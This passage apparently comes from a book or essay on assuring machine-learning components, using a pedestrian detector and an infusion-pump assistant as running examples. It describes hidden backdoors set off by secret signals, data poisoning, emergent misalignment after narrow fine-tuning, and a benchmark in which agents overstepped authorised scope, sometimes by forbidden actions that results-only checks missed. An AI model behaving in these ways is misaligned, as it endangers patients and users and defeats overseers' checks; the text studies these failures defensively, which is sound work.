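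They also acknowledge that a combination counts as covered after a single test, which shows only that someone tried the system there. If the system passes, the exact form of the calculation behind the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in that combination is below 95 per cent, a bound too weak to be useful. To show with the same confidence that the rate in each combination is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 passes in each, or 229 million in total. A simulator that ran a thousand encounters a second could do this in under three days, so it is feasible for a small network with five inputs, but not for one that takes camera images.

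### What a proof can add

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or a network has some property. Unlike testing, it can establish an absence.

Suppose a toy network decides whether to brake from the car's speed v, in metres per second, and the gap g to a stationary obstacle, in metres. It has two neurons and computes

20 × max(0, v − g) − 10 × max(0, g − v).

The car brakes if the result is above zero. An engineer can prove that it always brakes at speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second when the gap is between 5 and 8 metres. In that range v − g is at least 2, so the first neuron outputs at least 2, the second outputs 0, and the result is at least 40. She can also prove that the car never brakes at these speeds when the gap is more than 20 metres, because the first neuron then outputs 0 and the result is negative. Each proof covers infinitely many situations, which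 no amount of testing could do.

Both proofs are correct, but the network is dangerous. It brakes only when g is smaller than v, which is the faulty one-second rule in another form. At 20 metres per second the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it brakes too late and hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h. The second proof even guarantees that it won't brake in time. The engineer proved that the network meets her specification, but the specification was wrong.

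Larger networks need more than one line. Each neuron of this type either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once we know which neurons do which, the network reduces to linear equations. The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Its developers made an experimental version with 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that splits a problem into cases only when it has to. They listed ten properties the networks should have, including that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong turn to the right. They proved this property for one of the networks. For another property, they found an input that violated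 it. Engineers can use such an input to correct the network.

ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to this kind of proof because its inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed. An engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as a range of numbers, but nobody can write "a pedestrian in a dark coat" as a range of pixel values. For a camera, engineers usually prove a much weaker property called local robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of one particular picture will change the network's answer. The proof doesn't cover a different picture of the same street. *Science of Safe AI* adds that real disturbances, from things like rain and fog, don't change pixels in the small, tidy way these proofs assume.

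Verification tools have improved since 2017, and their developers now compare them in an annual competition with a growing set of standard problems. But *Science of Safe AI* says that size remains a serious obstacle and that strong guarantees for large language models are difficult to achieve in practice. Stefani and colleagues likewise wrote in 2026 that formal methods often struggle with deep neural networks.

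Even a complete set of proofs for a small network would cover only the properties someone had listed. An engineer can prove, for example, that a network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is more than some distance away. To prove that it has "no unintended function", she would need a definition of everything the network is supposed to do, and would then have to prove that the network matches it everywhere. Engineers generally train a network because they don't have such a definition.

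Rushby suggests combining the two kinds of evidence. A test supports a claim that a property holds most of the time, while a proof supports a claim that it always holds, provided the proof's assumptions are true. Proofs are easy to combine, since a system with two proven properties has both. Testers can then concentrate on the assumptions. For the toy network, they would check that the sensors report the correct speed and gap. Rushby concedes that the properties people can prove automatically are often weak and may have little to do with what the system is for.

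There is some evidence that different methods find different faults. Rushby cites a study in which automatic code analysis found significant numbers of anomalies in aircraft software at levels A and B, with no clear difference between the levels, although level A had been through stricter coverage tests. This might only mean that some suppliers develop both levels the same way, but it still suggests that adding a second kind of check is more useful than adding more tests of the first kind.

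### Hidden behaviour in bought-in components

A company that buys a trained network often receives the network's final numerical settings without the data or the training records. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that a dishonest supplier can deliver a network that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives a wrong answer of the supplier's choice when an input carries a secret signal. No test of the network's behaviour can distinguish it from one without this hidden behaviour in a realistic amount of computing time.

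The rule of three shows why more testing doesn't help. Suppose the signal depends on 64 yes-or-no details of a picture. A year of random tests at a billion a second would have less than a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it. The testers would report a tiny failure rate, which would be correct for ordinary traffic. But someone who knows the signal can paint it on the back of a lorry. The tests then no longer match actual use, because an attacker is choosing the input.

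The result is about deliberate sabotage, and it doesn't show that anyone has sold such a network. Testing can still be useful against accidental faults, because nobody has designed them to escape detection. An honest supplier could also pass on a sabotaged network without knowing. *Science of Safe AI* describes data poisoning, in which an attacker changes a small part of the training data to plant a behaviour that a signal sets off.

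A buyer who relies only on acceptance tests can't give the assurance that Marks asks for. Provenance, a trustworthy record of where the network came from, can supply part of it. The buyer can require the supplier to say who trained the network, on which data and with which program, and to sign the file cryptographically so that nobody can swap it later undetected. If the stakes are high enough, she can retrain the network herself on data she has checked. But provenance is evidence about people and procedures, so an honest supplier with perfect records can still deliver a wolf detector that responds to snow.

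The buyer can also use architecture to limit what the network can do, even if she can't find out what it contains. Rushby explains that aircraft computers need strict partitions between programs. Without them, a faulty program could overwrite another's memory or take all the processor's time, and engineers could no longer rely on what they had verified about each program separately. A purchased pedestrian detector should have its own partition, the fewest privileges it can work with, and a runtime monitor between it and the brakes.

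The architecture also has to guard against both braking unnecessarily and failing to brake when needed. If the car brakes only when the detector and a radar agree, a secret signal can't make it stop on an empty road, but one on a pedestrian's coat could stop it from braking for her. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the pedestrian is safer, but the radar may stop the car for a steel plate. A compromise is to let the radar alone trigger moderate braking, at 4 metres per second squared, and reserve full braking for when both agree. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the detector misses a pedestrian 14 metres ahead, the car still hits her, but at about 32 km/h.

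## General-purpose models as components

A pedestrian detector is designed for one task, but a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is trained to write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A company that builds one into a product needs only a small part of that. Aircraft engineers look for extra functions and remove them, whereas this company starts with a component whose functions are almost all extra and must then restrict it to the ones the product needs.

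### An assistant for one infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a fluid or drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose the maker adds a screen where nurses can type questions, and a language model answers them using the pump's manual. The assistant is meant to explain how to operate the pump, but the underlying model can also suggest a dose, diagnose the patient and write poetry.

| The nurse asks | The assistant should |
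|---|---|
| what an alarm means | explain it from the manual |
| how to change the battery in the maker's older pump | decline, because the steps differ |
| what rate will deliver the prescribed dose | send her to the pump's own dose calculator |
| whether the prescribed dose is too high | refer her to the prescriber or a pharmacist |
| what to do about a patient who has stopped breathing | tell her to call the emergency team |
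| for a sonnet | decline |

The sonnet is the easiest request to recognise as out of scope, and it matters least. The dose calculation is much closer to the assistant's real job. If a doctor prescribes 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a 70 kg patient, and the bag contains 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, the rate is 5 × 70 × 60 ÷ 1,600, or 13.1 millilitres an hour. If the model leaves out the 60, it will answer 0.2, and the patient will get almost none of the drug. The pump already has ordinary, verified software for this calculation, so the assistant has no reason to attempt it.

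Under a list of permitted topics, that calculation would probably count as "operating the pump" and be allowed. The maker instead has to define the scope by how an answer could affect a patient, which is harder to write down.

### Instructions

The easiest way to narrow a model is to state its task in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's question. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared such instructions with several ways of retraining or monitoring a model. In one experiment, they wanted a model with seven billion parameters to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising text, and refuse everything else. For the methods that need training, they supplied mathematics and programming requests as examples of what to refuse. They then tested the model on irrelevant requests of those kinds and of kinds that weren't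 in the examples.

| Method | Proper requests refused | Familiar irrelevant requests refused | Unfamiliar irrelevant requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Instructions alone let through more than half of the unfamiliar requests and made the model refuse one proper request in ten. This was a small model from 2023, and larger ones follow instructions better. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with detailed system prompts for 21 jobs, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt described what the assistant should and shouldn't answer, with examples and a standard refusal. The out-of-scope questions were factual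 exam questions, asked first plainly and then in a form that made them look relevant to the job.

Llama-3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, accepted 99.6 per cent of proper questions. It refused 70 per cent of the plain irrelevant ones but only 4 per cent of the disguised ones. GPT-5 refused 98 per cent of the plain questions and 63 per cent of the disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95 per cent of both kinds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than 99 per cent.

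So instructions can work quite well on a strong model, but even if Claude refuses 95 per cent of disguised questions, a user who tries 20 has about a 62 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9524²⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. They may not be. Lei and colleagues tested a human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 that normally refused almost all plain questions. Just after answering one disguised question, it refused 53 per cent of them.

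Nurses have little reason to disguise their questions to a pump, but they can do so by accident. A nurse who asks how to set the pump for a child with failing kidneys is asking what dose to give as well as which buttons to press.

A change in wording that improves one model can make another worse. Lei and colleagues added a short reminder of the instructions after each question. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85 per cent of disguised questions, up from 4 per cent, and still answered almost as many proper ones. But the same reminder cut the share of proper questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 97 to 57 per cent. A pump maker who changes the underlying model therefore has to test the whole prompt again.

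A bank's assistant that answers a chemistry question hasn't hurt anyone, but Lei and colleagues argue that if it was forbidden to answer, it is out of control and would probably break more serious limits too. That is plausible but not certain, because suppliers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, and a model could ignore the bank's limits on topics while still refusing those requests.

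The medical evidence is more relevant to the pump example. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether two popular models could be induced to give advice of the kind the FDA regulates as a medical device. The models readily did so across a range of scenarios, despite instructions to comply with the FDA's guidelines. These models are old now, and a current one would probably do better. But the instruction itself was part of the difficulty, because under the FDA's guidance, whether advice counts as a device function depends on factors such as how urgent the decision is, and a model can't always tell that from a typed question.

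### Filters

A filter is a separate check on what goes into the model or what comes out. Yunis and colleagues tested a filter that uses a small classifier network to accept or reject requests based on the language model's internal state. It was the best of their methods at catching unfamiliar requests, but it also rejected 19 per cent of proper ones.

Suppose nurses ask 10,000 questions and 200 are out of scope. A filter with those error rates would block 182 of the 200, but also about 1,860 questions the assistant should have answered. In a second experiment, where the accepted tasks were mathematics and programming, the classifier refused only 4 per cent of proper requests and caught 93 per cent of unfamiliar ones. At those rates it would block about 390 of the nurses' proper questions, which they might tolerate. The maker can't know which result to expect without testing the filter on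 real questions about the pump.

Filters on the output can be much simpler. Ordinary software can block any answer with a number that doesn't appear on the relevant page of the manual. This would catch most invented doses, but not a correct number attached to the wrong drug.

In a stricter design, the model only picks the answer that best fits the question from, say, 300 that the maker has approved, and ordinary software displays it. An engineer and a pharmacist can read all 300 in a few days, so they know everything the assistant could tell a nurse. The model may still pick the wrong answer, but testers can measure how often that happens. A nurse with an unusual problem, though, will get no useful answer, even when the model could have worked one out from two pages of the manual.

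### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. To limit a model to certain tasks, developers train it on relevant requests paired with good answers and irrelevant requests paired with refusals. In the first experiment by Yunis and colleagues, fine-tuning gave the best performance on the accepted tasks, but the fine-tuned model refused fewer unfamiliar requests than a model given only instructions.

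The likely reason is that the refusal examples were all mathematics and programming, so the model learned to refuse those. When the researchers reversed the tasks and trained the model to refuse six kinds of request, it refused 52 per cent of unfamiliar ones, compared with 28 per cent for instructions alone. Across their experiments, plain fine-tuning worked best when the refusal examples were diverse. These examples act as a specification, much as labelled pictures do for a pedestrian detector, and both can omit cases that nobody thought of.

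The most important requests to test are those that closely resemble the permitted task but fall outside it. Yunis and colleagues found that they could restrict a model to summarising news, and that most methods made it refuse other kinds of summary if those were among the refusal examples. A pump maker should therefore include many questions about its older pumps in its refusal examples, because giving a nurse the steps for the wrong pump is a more serious failure than answering an unrelated request, such as one for a poem.

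Circuit breakers, another method in the comparison, train the model so that an irrelevant request produces a different internal state than it used to, and the model then can't form a sensible answer. This method resisted deliberate attempts to get round it better than fine-tuning did, although no method came close to perfect. It was also hard to tune, since a small change in the number of training steps could greatly change performance. When Yunis and colleagues asked one such model for a letter to its younger self, it printed the words "words" and "TV" over and over. A nurse responding to an alarm needs a clear refusal, so ordinary software would have to catch the gibberish and display one.

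Developers can also change a model's internal state while it runs, without retraining it. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies this to models that take pictures as well as text, and gives examples in which the model refuses out-of-scope questions and still answers the others. Results on text models are modest. Lei and colleagues used a similar technique on a bank assistant with four billion parameters, which then refused 45 per cent of disguised questions, up from 24 per cent. They had to search for the right settings for each model and task.

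### When narrow training has broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones, in ways an engineer might not expect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the answers contained code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people, but when asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026.

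According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of the unrelated prompts, and the more capable GPT-4.1 to about 50 per cent. Other researchers have produced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes in its review of the field that training on bad medical advice also produces the effect.

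One explanation in that review is that training finds the broad change more easily than the narrow one. To write insecure code but stay helpful everywhere else, a model has to learn when to behave badly. A model that becomes generally malicious fits the same examples without having to learn that distinction. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment that is broad but varies considerably from one test question to another.

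A pump maker has no plan to train its assistant on bad advice. Betley and colleagues found no such effect when they trained on secure code, and the effect also disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code for a security class. The apparent intention behind the examples therefore seems to matter more than the flaws, so an honest maker with a few outdated pages in its training data is probably safe from this failure. But *Knowingly Wrong* also cites work in which the effect arose from training rewards with no harmful content, so clean data may not fully prevent it.

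The maker must therefore test a fine-tuned model outside its task as well as inside it, though even these tests may miss misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on common remedies, such as mixing in harmless data or fine-tuning again on good examples. The remedies hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared when a prompt resembled the original training data, as nurses' questions to a pump assistant do.

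### Removing abilities

Instructions, filters and fine-tuning are meant to stop a model from using unwanted abilities, but they leave those abilities in the model. Deleting the abilities would be closer to what an aircraft engineer does with dead code. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI* by pruning, which means removing the parts of a network that a chosen task doesn't need.

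The researchers began with small artificial networks that had learned two separate skills, and removed the neurons that mattered least to one of them. The other, unwanted skill often survived. Even after they had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining could often bring back some of the unwanted one, because the two shared neurons. How much they shared depended on the random numbers at the start of training. When the researchers first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero, they could prune further, and the unwanted skill didn't come back.

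Michaud and colleagues then pruned a language model with about a billion parameters to specialise it in predicting Python code. Pruning and retraining the model took much less data than training one of the same size from scratch. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of "Python" neurons to keep. They acknowledge that they didn't test what else their pruned language models could still do, so we don't know how much narrower the models became.

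This is discouraging for the pump maker. A model's ability to explain an alarm in plain English probably shares most of its mechanisms with the ability to write a sonnet, and may share many with the ability to recommend a dose.

### Training a small model for one task

A maker could avoid the problem by never giving the model the extra abilities. This works only if a network can learn the task from narrow data, and Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show that it sometimes can't.

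The network's input is a row of 64 ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, it must determine whether a particular group of four positions contains an odd or even number of ones. The composite task is to do the same for all sixteen positions together. The network is not given the relevant positions in any of the tasks. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen.

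None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone had learned it after two billion examples. When the training data also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned it. These networks probably first learn to answer for each group of four positions, then combine the four answers. Without the simple tasks, a network has to find all sixteen positions at once.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived and that self-driving cars work without being trained on the whole internet. Still, language seems to have this layered structure. A pump's manual might contain 50,000 words, far too few to teach a network that "it keeps beeping" and "the alarm won't clear" mean the same thing.

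How much general ability the pump needs depends on what the maker asks the model to do. Writing fluent answers to any question takes a lot, but matching a question to one of 300 approved answers takes much less, and a small model with some general language training may be enough. A small model would also be easier to test and would give anyone who got past the filters less ability to misuse.

### How medical regulators see these products

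The pump is a medical device, but the assistant's status depends on what its maker intends it to do. American law exempts some software that supports health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. An assistant that explains alarms may well stay outside the device rules, but one that recommends a rate for a particular patient probably falls within them.

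Suppliers of general-purpose models usually say that people shouldn't use them for clinical decisions. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that the public increasingly does so anyway, and that models intended to influence clinical decisions fall under existing device regulations, which they probably don't meet. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, a study of children's heart recordings, warns that medical use can trigger requirements these models weren't designed to meet. When Weissman and colleagues wrote in 2024, the FDA hadn't authorised any language model for clinical decision support.

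These rules rely on intended purpose, which users can disregard, as when a doctor uses an eye-screening program on a patient it wasn't meant for. Unusually, a product built on a language model can also go outside its intended purpose without any misuse, for example when a pump assistant displays a dose the user didn't ask for. The maker can't blame the user for that, even if the manual states the intended use.

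Model updates are another difficulty. European and British rules require makers to control and assess changes to a device, and the FDA will approve some changes in advance if the maker has described them. But many companies use a general-purpose model over the internet, and the supplier may replace it every few months. A pump maker that wants its test results to stay valid needs a contract for a fixed version or its own copy of the model.

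### Excessive agency

So far the assistant can only display text, and a nurse decides what to do with it. Many companies now connect language models to tools that let the models search files, send messages or operate other software. A model that plans and carries out a series of such actions is called an agent. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models, and traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

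Suppose the pump maker lets its assistant read the pump's log and request maintenance.

| Excess | On the pump | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The tool for reading the log can also erase it. | Supply a tool that can only read. |
| Permissions | The assistant's account can reach every pump in the hospital. | Give it an account for this pump alone. |
| Autonomy | The assistant can take a pump out of service without asking. | Have a nurse confirm on the pump's own keypad. |

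The first two limits apply least privilege to a component that nobody can fully inspect, and they work regardless of what the model outputs. The third is weaker because a nurse who has confirmed forty sensible requests will probably confirm the forty-first without reading it. The maker should therefore save confirmation for actions that matter. The maker should also leave out any tool that can change the infusion rate, because no approved answer in the manual needs one.

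### Evidence from 2026 on authorised scope

If agents reliably respected the limits in their instructions, designers could worry less about which tools to give them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tested whether eight models respected such limits on 30 computer-security tasks. In each task, the agent had permission to test a simulated system, but it could reach its goal only by doing something its instructions forbade. In one, the agent had to find a code in a helpdesk ticket that its account couldn't open. Changing the ticket's owner would have revealed the code, but the instructions prohibited that. The right course was to try the permitted routes, fail, and report the failure.

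The agents stayed within scope in 34 to 87 per cent of runs, depending on the model. They broke the rules in 558 of 1,440 runs. An automatic check on whether the agent had submitted the code caught only 227 of these. Another AI model, reading the full record of each run, found the other 331. In 46 of those, the agent had obtained the code by a forbidden action but hadn't submitted it, so a test that looked only at results would have counted the agent as staying within scope.

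A human expert checked a sample of the AI model's verdicts and agreed with 72 per cent of those that found a violation, so Caldwell and colleagues lowered the range to 38 to 96 per cent. The tasks also had no permitted route to completion, which puts more pressure on an agent than ordinary work, where such a route usually exists.

How often a model stayed within scope had no simple relationship to its ability. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81 per cent of the tasks when it had no restrictions and stayed within scope in 70 per cent of restricted runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71 per cent and stayed within scope in 34 per cent. Trinity Large Thinking stayed within scope most often but could solve 12 per cent of the tasks, so its result may partly reflect how seldom it got near the boundary. Stating the rules in a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference. Caldwell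 and colleagues conclude that companies should state the scope clearly but rely on technical barriers and monitoring to enforce it.

A pump maker can't assume that the model it buys will be obedient, or that a more capable model will be more obedient. If the model exceeded its authority in the maker's own tests, the maker can't give a hospital the assurance that design ethics requires unless technical limits stop the model from doing so again.

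### Generality and unforeseen cases

The best argument for a general-purpose model is that it can handle cases its designers didn't foresee. For example, a nurse may describe an alarm in broken English, or report a combination of symptoms that no manual covers. A narrow program fails on such cases because it is built to handle only the ones its designers anticipated.

Some medical evidence suggests that specialised tools aren't always better at their speciality than general-purpose models. *Large language models rewrite the diagnostic rheumatology playbook* (Benavent, Roig-Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a comparison on 60 written cases of rare rheumatic disease. Four general-purpose models named the exact disease in 35 per cent of cases, while three dedicated diagnostic systems did so in 8.9 per cent and took several times as long. Most of the cases had already been published, so the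 models may have seen some of them in training, but ten were unpublished.

Khlaaf objects that a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its safety. Testers can sample a nurse's questions about one pump, but not everything that anyone might ask a model about medicine, and each new patient may differ from all the earlier ones. A general model's abilities may help in an unforeseen case, but almost by definition nobody has tested them in that case.

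Khlaaf rejects the idea that a model with good enough values wouldn't need a narrow scope. She regards alignment with human values as one more system requirement, and a system can do harm while meeting its requirements. Even if a pump assistant has good values, the dose it suggests may be wrong.

Generality is worth much more in a tool that suggests ideas to an expert than in one that acts on its own or whose users act without checking its output. A rheumatologist with a puzzling patient can use a list of suggestions that is wrong 65 per cent of the time, because she will order tests before she treats anyone. The same error rate would be unacceptable in an assistant whose advice a tired nurse follows immediately.

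A product can also use a model's generality in one part and exclude it from another. The pump assistant can use a broad model to interpret questions, even if it can reply only with approved answers. If a nurse types that her patient has gone blue, a phrase that appears nowhere in the manual, the model could still match it to the instruction to call the emergency team. The product can then handle wording its designers didn't foresee without relying on the model to generate resuscitation advice.

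Some questions will still have no approved answer. The assistant should pass those to a technician or pharmacist who can answer immediately, and the maker should review them every month and write new answers where nurses need them. This is slower than letting the model write its own answers, and nurses will occasionally wait for help the model could have given correctly. The delay is usually worth it on a device where a misplaced decimal point can kill a patient.
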